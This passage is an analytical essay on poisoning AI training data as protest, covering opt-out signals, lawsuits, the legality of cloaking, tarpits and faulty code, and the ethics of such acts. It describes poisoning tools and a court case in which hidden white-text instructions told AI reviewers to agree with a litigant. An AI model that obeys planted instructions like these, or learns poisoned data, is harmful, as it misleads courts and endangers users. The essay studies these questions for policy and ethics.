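Developers may also tolerate some poison. The media researcher Robbie Fordyce told AdNews that companies are "prepared to take the poisoning" on Reddit because they want the grammar, vocabulary and jargon in its other posts. Fordyce said companies prefer human-written text to synthetic data, which is generated by models, but are running out of it. This is an outsider's opinion, but it would explain why a forum full of false stories hasn't made Reddit worthless for training. It also suggests developers' growing use of synthetic data has more to do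 with scarcity than with fear of poison.

The platforms that host the data do some of the cleaning. Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements to its detection systems block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. These figures cover all kinds of manipulation, most of it probably unrelated to protest. Reddit took no action against the r/poisonai forum.

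The clearest precautions against poisoned data were responses to researchers and a Russian-linked network. The maintainers of six image datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues demonstrated their attack, and the TildeOpen team excluded the Pravda network from its data. Nobody has documented a similar response to poisoning by artists.

### Easier ways to refuse training

Developers began to offer opt-outs before Nightshade was available. According to Thunderbit, which sells web-scraping software, OpenAI introduced GPTBot, its crawler for training data, in August 2023. Website owners can refuse it in their robots.txt files. OpenAI treats its search crawler separately, so owners can refuse training and still have their sites appear in ChatGPT's search results.

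OpenAI also introduced a form for artists that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* (2023) reported that artists had to upload every picture they wanted excluded from future training, with a description of each. The concept artist Reid Southen estimated that this would take months and called the process "a charade". OpenAI would not say how many people had completed the form. It also designed its new image generator, DALL-E 3, to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Nightshade cannot have caused either step. Glaze was already in use, so the timing doesn't rule out some influence from cloaking, but several artists had also been suing image-generator companies for months.

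The largest change came on 30 October 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a single opt-out from AI training. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a proposal by Kelley, an Anthropic employee, describes the technical details. The method puts a purpose, AI training, where a robots.txt file normally names a crawler. Every participating company then follows the same rule, and site owners don't need to add an entry whenever a new crawler appears.

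OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives convenience as the company's reason and does not mention poisoning. On the same day, OpenAI published *Fair use benefits everyone*, whose title suggests the company still thinks copyright law allows it to train without permission.

*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces the proposal to years of disputes between publishers and crawler operators. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, had started work on AI preferences nearly two years earlier, partly because of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code promise to respect websites' machine-readable preferences.

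The new opt-out is still voluntary. Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and publishers depend on each company to honour it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). All four companies have promised support by 2027, on different timetables. Website owners who opt out at Microsoft through two older settings, NoArchive and NoCache, will lose that opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

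Cooper notes that the proposal also has no separate setting for search, although publishers' attention has moved from training to the use of their pages in AI answers. Google plans to apply the training opt-out to grounding in Gemini, in which the chatbot bases its answers on retrieved pages, but developers do not agree on how to treat retrieval. In December 2025 OpenAI deleted a statement that ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them, complies with robots.txt. In February 2026 Anthropic promised that all three of its crawlers would comply, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing. Both companies faced the same poisoning tools, so poisoning is unlikely to explain the difference.

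Midjourney and Stability AI, which specialise in image generation, were not among the four companies that made this concession. If Nightshade had forced it, one might expect them to be among the first to make it, though OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also offer image generators.

### Lawsuits, licences and blocking

Artists turned to the courts before they had Nightshade. Kelly McKernan, a painter from Nashville, was already suing Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt when *'I had rent due yesterday, and I'm $200 short'* (Noveck and O'Brien, 2023) reported on artists' legal fight with AI companies that August. In late October a judge dismissed several of the claims but let a copyright claim continue. The companies denied wrongdoing. McKernan was also eager to use the new tools, and told NPR that they offered immediate protection while the lawsuits moved slowly. Nobody has pointed to a judgment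 or law that gives poisoning as a reason.

Legal claims also put a price on using data without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. A company's lawyers can use that figure to estimate the risk of using other pirated books. No comparable figure exists for the damage from poisoned pictures or text.

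Licensing also began before Nightshade. OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's news archive in July 2023, and in early 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit for access to its posts, reportedly about $60 million a year. Sellers like these have large archives and can threaten to sue or cut off access. Few artists can do either on the same scale, and cloaking their pictures doesn't give them that bargaining power.

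Blocking is also far more common than poisoning, as far as anyone can measure. In September 2026, about 87,000 of 668,523 sampled websites (13 per cent) had rules for AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Zhang and colleagues identified only eight disclosed addresses that served tarpit or poisoned pages. The true number is certainly higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to match the number of sites with crawler rules.

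A block by a web host is stronger than robots.txt because it works without the crawler's cooperation, as Liu (2025) notes in a study of how visual artists can keep crawlers out. Cloudflare can apply such blocks for many customers at once. It has also added its own signals to robots.txt, including one for AI answers, but it was unclear at launch whether Google would comply, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews*.

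In July 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that Google, and apparently Microsoft, used the same crawler identity for search and for AI training. Site owners who refused training could therefore disappear from search. Willison (2026) wondered whether Cloudflare had enough influence to make the companies reconsider. Less than four months later, both companies backed the shared opt-out. This doesn't prove that Cloudflare caused the change, but its blocks threatened the companies with an immediate loss of pages, which no poisoning campaign has done.

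Competition law adds to the pressure. According to PPC Land, obligations under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 were due to take effect on 3 December 2026, requiring controls over uses of web pages, including grounding.

### Who bears the cost?

Poisoning could hurt small developers more than large ones. A large company can buy clean data, run its own crawlers and build its own Nightshade detector. A university team or volunteer project often relies on public data, much of it from Common Crawl, and could not pay anything close to 60 million dollars a year for Reddit's posts. If Nightshade's makers succeeded in pushing developers to license data, the richest companies could adapt most easily.

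So far, blocking has probably harmed open projects more than poisoning has. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3 per cent of the sites it sampled refuse Common Crawl's crawler. That is the highest share for any crawler on its list, compared with 38.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPTBot and 37.5 per cent for Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Site owners have a reason to refuse it, since large companies can also train on Common Crawl's archive. But those companies can collect pages themselves or pay for them, while a small research group may have no other source.

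Blocking crawlers also affects people outside AI. Techdirt, which defends automated access, points out that journalists use crawlers to investigate discrimination and the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old versions of websites.

Open datasets contain very little poison. Zhang and colleagues found a single tarpit page, in Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset. A Hugging Face employee had welcomed artists' tools in 2023. All the confirmed cases involve open data, but outsiders can't search the companies' private datasets, which may contain just as much poison.

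Open projects can also publish their defences, such as good filters or lists of tarpit addresses, for other teams to use. An academic group can ask the LightShed team for its code and may not have to build its own Nightshade detector.

Some artists would regard harm to open developers as intended. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and fine-tune it to imitate a particular artist, and Stability AI, which released it, is one of the companies McKernan sued. A university team that uses web text to study language models gives artists much less cause for complaint. But if the team relies on Common Crawl, it may receive the same poisoned pages as a large company, because a website owner who serves poison to a public archive cannot choose who trains on it.

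## Is poisoning as protest lawful, and can it be justified?

No court appears to have ruled on whether people may legally poison data that AI developers collect from the web. Legality probably depends on where the false data is, how it reaches the developer and what its author meant it to do. An artist who cloaks a drawing has a strong legal position in the United States and Britain, while someone who plants faulty code on a shared platform has a much weaker one.

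### Damage without authorisation

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers more than break-ins. It also applies to anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer (U.S. Code, 2008). Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected, and damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program.

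In an early analysis, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Kumar, Albert and colleagues concluded that this provision could plausibly cover poisoning. Their example was an experiment on medical data in which poisoned records changed the recommended doses of a tenth of patients by 359 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the records were "code" that damaged the model. The researchers were less sure about systems that the public is invited to teach, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They asked when an innocuous input becomes malicious and when a model counts as damaged.

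Kumar, Penney and colleagues went further in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) and called poisoning a violation on its face. But they assumed that the attacker had an account with an AI service and fed it false data through queries. A website owner is in a different position, because the server sends a page only when a crawler requests it.

The law can be read either way even when people submit the data themselves. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) imagine a lender that asks the public to rate behaviour as risky or cautious. Some teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures, all rated cautious. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of such pictures, then gets a loan and defaults. A prosecutor could argue that the group planted a false association in the model, while the defence could argue that they only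 used the system as designed. In *United States v. Kane*, a court refused to apply the act to a man who won money by pressing a poker machine's buttons in an order that exposed a fault.

A prosecutor would also have to prove intent, and some toolmakers' public statements could help prove it. Poison Fountain states on its website that it wants to damage AI systems. The creator of the crawler tarpit Nepenthes called it "deliberately malicious code" on its download page, as 404 Media reported, and suggested using it "offensively" to waste AI companies' computing power. Damage would be harder to prove, since nobody has shown that any protest tool has harmed a commercial model. Losses must usually total at least $5,000, unless the conduct threatens health or safety, injures someone or affects many computers. The act also punishes attempts, so failing to cause damage is not a complete defence.

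Breaking a website's terms of use carries less risk under the act than it once did. Some courts used to treat it as exceeding authorised access, a separate offence. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who searched a police database for information to sell. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) says that, under this ruling, misusing a site that one may lawfully access does not violate the act. The decision did not concern the provision on damage, which poses the greater risk to a poisoner.

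Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* finds that the law after *Van Buren* has a gap for hidden instructions that an AI system reads on a web page, because the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their access. It compares this attack with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Lawyers treat SQL injection as unauthorised because it makes the form do something its owner never intended. That comparison seems to favour the poisoner, since a crawler that collects a false page is doing what its operator built it to do.

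Demanding money would change the legal position, because another provision of the U.S. Code covers threats to damage a protected computer with intent to extort something of value. An artist who hopes that cloaking will lead companies to buy licences has made no such threat, but someone who offered to stop poisoning a company's data for a fee might have made one.

### Britain and the European Union

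Under section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by knowingly doing something unauthorised to a computer with the intention of impairing a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about these effects is enough. The offender need not have a particular computer in mind, so it is no defence that the poison was meant for any crawler that collected it.

Much would depend on whether the developer had consented to receiving the poisoned data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of an email system consents to receiving ordinary emails, but not emails meant to disrupt it. A prosecutor could argue that a company that runs a crawler likewise consents to receiving web pages, but not pages meant to spoil its model. The defence could answer that the crawler requested the page,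 whereas the employer never asked for the emails.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine, to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and not on the poisoner. Poisoning may still break member states' own laws on computer crime. Many chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 does not cover them. Calo and colleagues proposed something similar for the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission could take action against companies whose AI products are too easy to trick.

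### Four acts compared

**Cloaking one's own picture** is the safest form of protest. Calo and colleagues compare someone who defaces a stop sign to mislead driverless cars with someone who wears make-up that defeats face recognition. The techniques are closely related, but people have a right to paint their own faces and no right to alter a stop sign. Artists have a similar right to alter their own drawings, and in Britain they are also authorised to change files on their own computers. Glaze, which is meant to protect an artist's style, is easier to defend than Nightshade, which is meant to damage a model. However, Calo and colleagues warn that US law does not clearly distinguish the stop sign from the make-up. A court that convicted someone over the sign might find it hard to acquit a traveller whose make-up fooled airport cameras.

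A developer could also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs. It might claim trespass to chattels, which means interference with movable property, in this case its computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim against a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, because the emails hadn't damaged the company's computers or slowed them down. A cloaked picture doesn't slow a computer down either. Stuff reports the view that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service, but those terms normally bind only people who have agreed to them, which an artist with no account hasn't done. The site that hosts the pictures may have its own rules, though.

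**Serving false pages on one's own site** carries more risk, because the owner sends the crawler content made to mislead it. A tarpit that wastes a company's computing power also looks a little like a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a US appeals court let a builder sue a trade union under the computer-fraud act for directing large numbers of calls and emails at the company. But the union contacted the builder, whereas a tarpit only responds to a crawler's requests, and the crawler can stop making them at any time. The owner's position is strongest if robots.txt disallowed those pages, and weakest if the pages make damaging false claims about real people, who could sue for defamation whether or not any model learned the claims.

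**Editing Wikipedia** to add falsehoods damages a resource that belongs to others. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, lets anyone edit, but its terms prohibit posting false content with intent to deceive. In the United States, breaking those terms is unlikely to be a crime in itself after *Van Buren*. In Britain, a prosecutor could argue that the edit directly impaired the reliability of the foundation's data and, citing *Lennon*, that permission to edit did not extend to sabotage. In practice, the usual penalty is a ban. Accurate, sourced edits like those animal advocates make raise none of these problems if they follow Wikipedia's rules.

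**Uploading faulty code to public repositories** is probably the riskiest of the four, because other programmers may run it. If the author meant the code to corrupt their files and it does, this is close to the offence of spreading malicious software. If the author meant only to mislead a model, a programmer who suffered a loss might still sue for negligence, since it is foreseeable that people will reuse public code. Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for faults, but a court may not let that protect someone who planted the fault deliberately. The hosting platform can also delete the code and close the account. A clear warning, such as the notice that CoProtector adds to poisoned repositories, would reduce the danger to programmers and improve the author's defence.

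### Has anyone been sued or charged?

There appears to be no publicly known lawsuit or criminal charge against a protester for poisoning training data. In the nearest case, a Connecticut judge in August 2026 sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group. His motions contained instructions, hidden as white text on a white background, for any AI system reviewing them to agree with his arguments. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes this as apparently the first US decision to punish such an attack on a court. The decision was based on a litigant's duty of good faith, which a website owner does not owe to a crawler.

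AI companies have reasons not to sue. To prove damage, a company might have to disclose what it trained on and how it got the poisoned page, which could help the defendant bring a copyright claim in return. It would also have to admit in public that the poison had worked.

Legal writing since 2024 gives protesters little clear guidance. Bick (2024), a lawyer, calls "poisoning AI" a "legal self-help technique", but uses the term for modifying an AI algorithm to produce chosen errors, not for altering data that other people's models learn from. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, classes data poisoning as a crime without considering intent, damage or authorisation, which is too broad. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) is about researchers who need to feed AI systems false information to test them. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*,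 by the British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, advises on how to buy and govern AI systems safely.

### The argument for civil disobedience

Even if some poisoning is illegal, it might still be justified. In April 2026, Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University in Australia argued in The Conversation that poisoning can be a form of civil disobedience. Their article places it in the tradition of Rosa Parks, who refused to move to the back of a segregated bus in Alabama, and of workers who broke farm machinery to win better conditions.

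The article starts from the premise that a practice can be legal and still seriously unjust. AI companies operate with government approval, yet their products may threaten people's privacy, copyright, jobs and safety. The article cites an estimate that generative AI endangers more than 2.4 million jobs in Britain's creative industries. It then quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". It concludes that poisoning could be consistent with the principles of justice behind democratic institutions if it aims, for example, to prevent mass unemployment or protect elections.

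Rawls set stricter conditions for civil disobedience than the article mentions. He defined it as a public, non-violent breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies, by people who accept the legal consequences. They should normally have tried legal means first, and the injustice should be serious and clear. The article treats Parks's protest and machine-breaking as one tradition. Parks broke the rule openly, and the police arrested her. Breaking machines at night is also a form of protest, but Rawls would not have called it civil disobedience.

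Rawls defines civil disobedience as illegal, so it is not a defence that lawful acts need, such as when an artist may lawfully cloak a drawing. The defence matters most for the acts with the weakest legal position, such as false edits and faulty code.

#### Openness

Most people who poison data conceal which sites or data they have poisoned. According to Ars Technica, the creator of Nepenthes discouraged website owners from revealing that they had installed it. He said a handful of owners had contacted him, but most people were "being quiet about it". The anonymous developer of Poison Fountain has announced the project's aim but hides the errors in its data.

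Not every kind of poisoning has to be secret. *Train in Vain* (2026) presents a method of poisoning code without changing what the programs do. It recommends disclosing the poison in the project's documentation or licence and giving authorised users a clean copy, and it advises against using the method by default in collaborative open-source projects. Disclosure suits an owner who only wants AI developers to leave the code alone, but it is useless to someone who needs them to train on the poisoned code.

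#### Last resort

People whose work appears in training data have legal options, at least in theory. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists claims that US website owners may be able to bring against scrapers, including copyright infringement, breach of contract and computer fraud. Large companies can bring such claims. LinkedIn sued the data company Proxycurl in January 2025, and Proxycurl shut down that July, citing LinkedIn's "unlimited war chest", according to Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They've Struggled to Block*.

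Illustrators generally don't have the money for a long lawsuit. The lawyer Matthew Butterick, in *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”*, expects that a scraper sued in a state court for ignoring robots.txt would argue that federal copyright law overrides the claim. The plaintiff would then have to bring a copyright case in federal court, which few individual writers are likely to do. Yacura (2024), in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, writes that Glaze and Nightshade offer some reassurance until stricter rules exist.

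Poisoning became harder to justify as a last resort in October 2026, when four large AI companies backed a shared opt-out. A website owner can hardly call it one without first trying both the opt-out and blocking crawlers. Someone whose pictures are already in a dataset has a better case that legal means have failed, but new poison will not remove those pictures. People who poison models because they fear human extinction can still campaign and vote for regulation, even if they doubt it will come in time.

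#### Proportion

A response is proportionate if the harm it risks is no greater than the wrong justifies. Glaze fits this definition well because it mainly makes a model worse at copying the artist who used it. Nightshade affects everyone who asks a poisoned model for a picture of, say, a dog, but its makers aim only to make unlicensed training expensive. Poison Fountain has no such limit, because its supporters want to damage AI systems in general.

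Whether poisoning is justified also depends on its harm to the environment. Eric Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, explains why he feeds false text to crawlers on his website and admits to feeling guilty about the energy this might waste. He answers that organisations cause most of the harm and push the responsibility onto individuals. That is a reason to blame companies more, but it doesn't reduce the electricity that a tarpit uses.

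#### Accepting the consequences

Anonymous poisoners fail this condition. In Rawls's account, protesters who accept punishment show the public that they respect the law in general and sincerely object to an injustice. A person who uploads faulty code under a false name gives no such assurance, and outsiders cannot distinguish the protest from vandalism or a foreign government's operation.

Defenders of poisoning can reply that it should be judged as self-defence or resistance, not as civil disobedience. Nobody expects people who hide from surveillance to give their names to the authorities. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising an author's style by replacing letters with lookalikes, calls poisoning a response to data exploitation and privacy violations. It advocates "a state of mind, not vigilantism" and adds, "If everyone wants your data, oblige them."

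Self-defence, however, justifies only what is needed to stop a threat, and it should be aimed at whoever poses the threat. Glaze fits these limits well because its cloak protects the work from the person copying it, whereas a false Wikipedia article protects nobody's work and misleads readers first. Vincent and colleagues write that whether people see poisoning as dissidence or sabotage depends on the society and the details of the case.

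### When the poison reaches somebody else

A poisoned model is most likely to harm its users, who had no part in collecting the data. Poison Fountain's program with the reversed condition, for example, writes an empty value whenever there is a list to write out. Suppose a coding assistant has learned this mistake, and a programmer at a clinic asks it for a function to copy patients' allergies into a new records system. The function would write an empty value for every patient who has allergies. Each of these records would look normal, because patients without allergies have empty entries too, and a doctor could prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

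The clinic shares the blame because it should have tested the program, and so does the AI company, which should have checked its training data. But the person who wrote the error hoped a model would learn it, and is still responsible even if others were careless. This kind of harm is unlikely, because scattered errors have little effect on a large model. A poisoner who uses that as a defence also concedes that the protest doesn't work.

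Cloaking one's own art differs from poisoning code used in medicine in more than the size of the harm. Someone who asks a generator to imitate a living illustrator and gets a poor picture has lost nothing the illustrator owed them, but everyone has a duty not to put patients in danger. The user can also see that the picture is bad and throw it away, while neither the doctor nor the patient can see the error in the code. Cloaking mainly affects people who want to copy that artist, whereas faulty code may reach anyone.

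Nightshade falls between the two. A user who asks for a dog and gets a cat can easily spot the error, which is rarely dangerous, but that user may not have wanted to copy any artist. Developers also use captioned pictures to train software that recognises objects, where a mistake could matter more. Planted medical text is closer to the faulty code, since patients may act on a wrong answer that they have no way to check. Gyevnár and colleagues tested whether false datasets could mislead AI research agents. They protected their files with a password and oppose carrying out such attacks "under any circumstances".

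### The best objection on each side

In *AI poisoning*, a Polish essay on resistance to AI, Wilkowski (2026) points to a dilemma for protesters. Attacks on one user or one system achieve little, because the company repairs the fault and the product keeps improving. To be effective, an attack would have to make AI useless for at least some purposes, especially the most critical ones. But failures in those uses hurt people most. If so, the more pressure poisoning puts on companies, the harder it is to justify.

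Defenders can answer that strikes also work by inconveniencing the public, and most people accept that some strikes are justified. The comparison helps those who label their poison or confine it to their own work more than it helps Poison Fountain. Strikers usually announce a strike in advance so the public can make other arrangements, and hospital staff often keep emergency care running. Someone who hides errors in code cannot exempt hospitals from the effects or remove the errors when the dispute ends.

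The protesters' best argument is that people have no duty to keep their work useful to a company that takes it without consent, so a company that scrapes a site after being asked not to is to blame if its model gets worse. The objection is that owning something does not entitle a person to set a trap in it. Someone who poisons their own lunch to punish a colleague who keeps stealing it is still responsible when the colleague falls ill, and the harm from a poisoned model can also reach millions of the company's customers.

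An artist can reply that a cloaked drawing is more like a lock than a trap, because it harms no one who looks at it and is unsuitable only for a use the artist never allowed. This reply is convincing for Glaze and for openly marked code that still runs correctly. It fails for a program that looks correct but has a hidden fault, because many people who might trust that program never took anything from its author.
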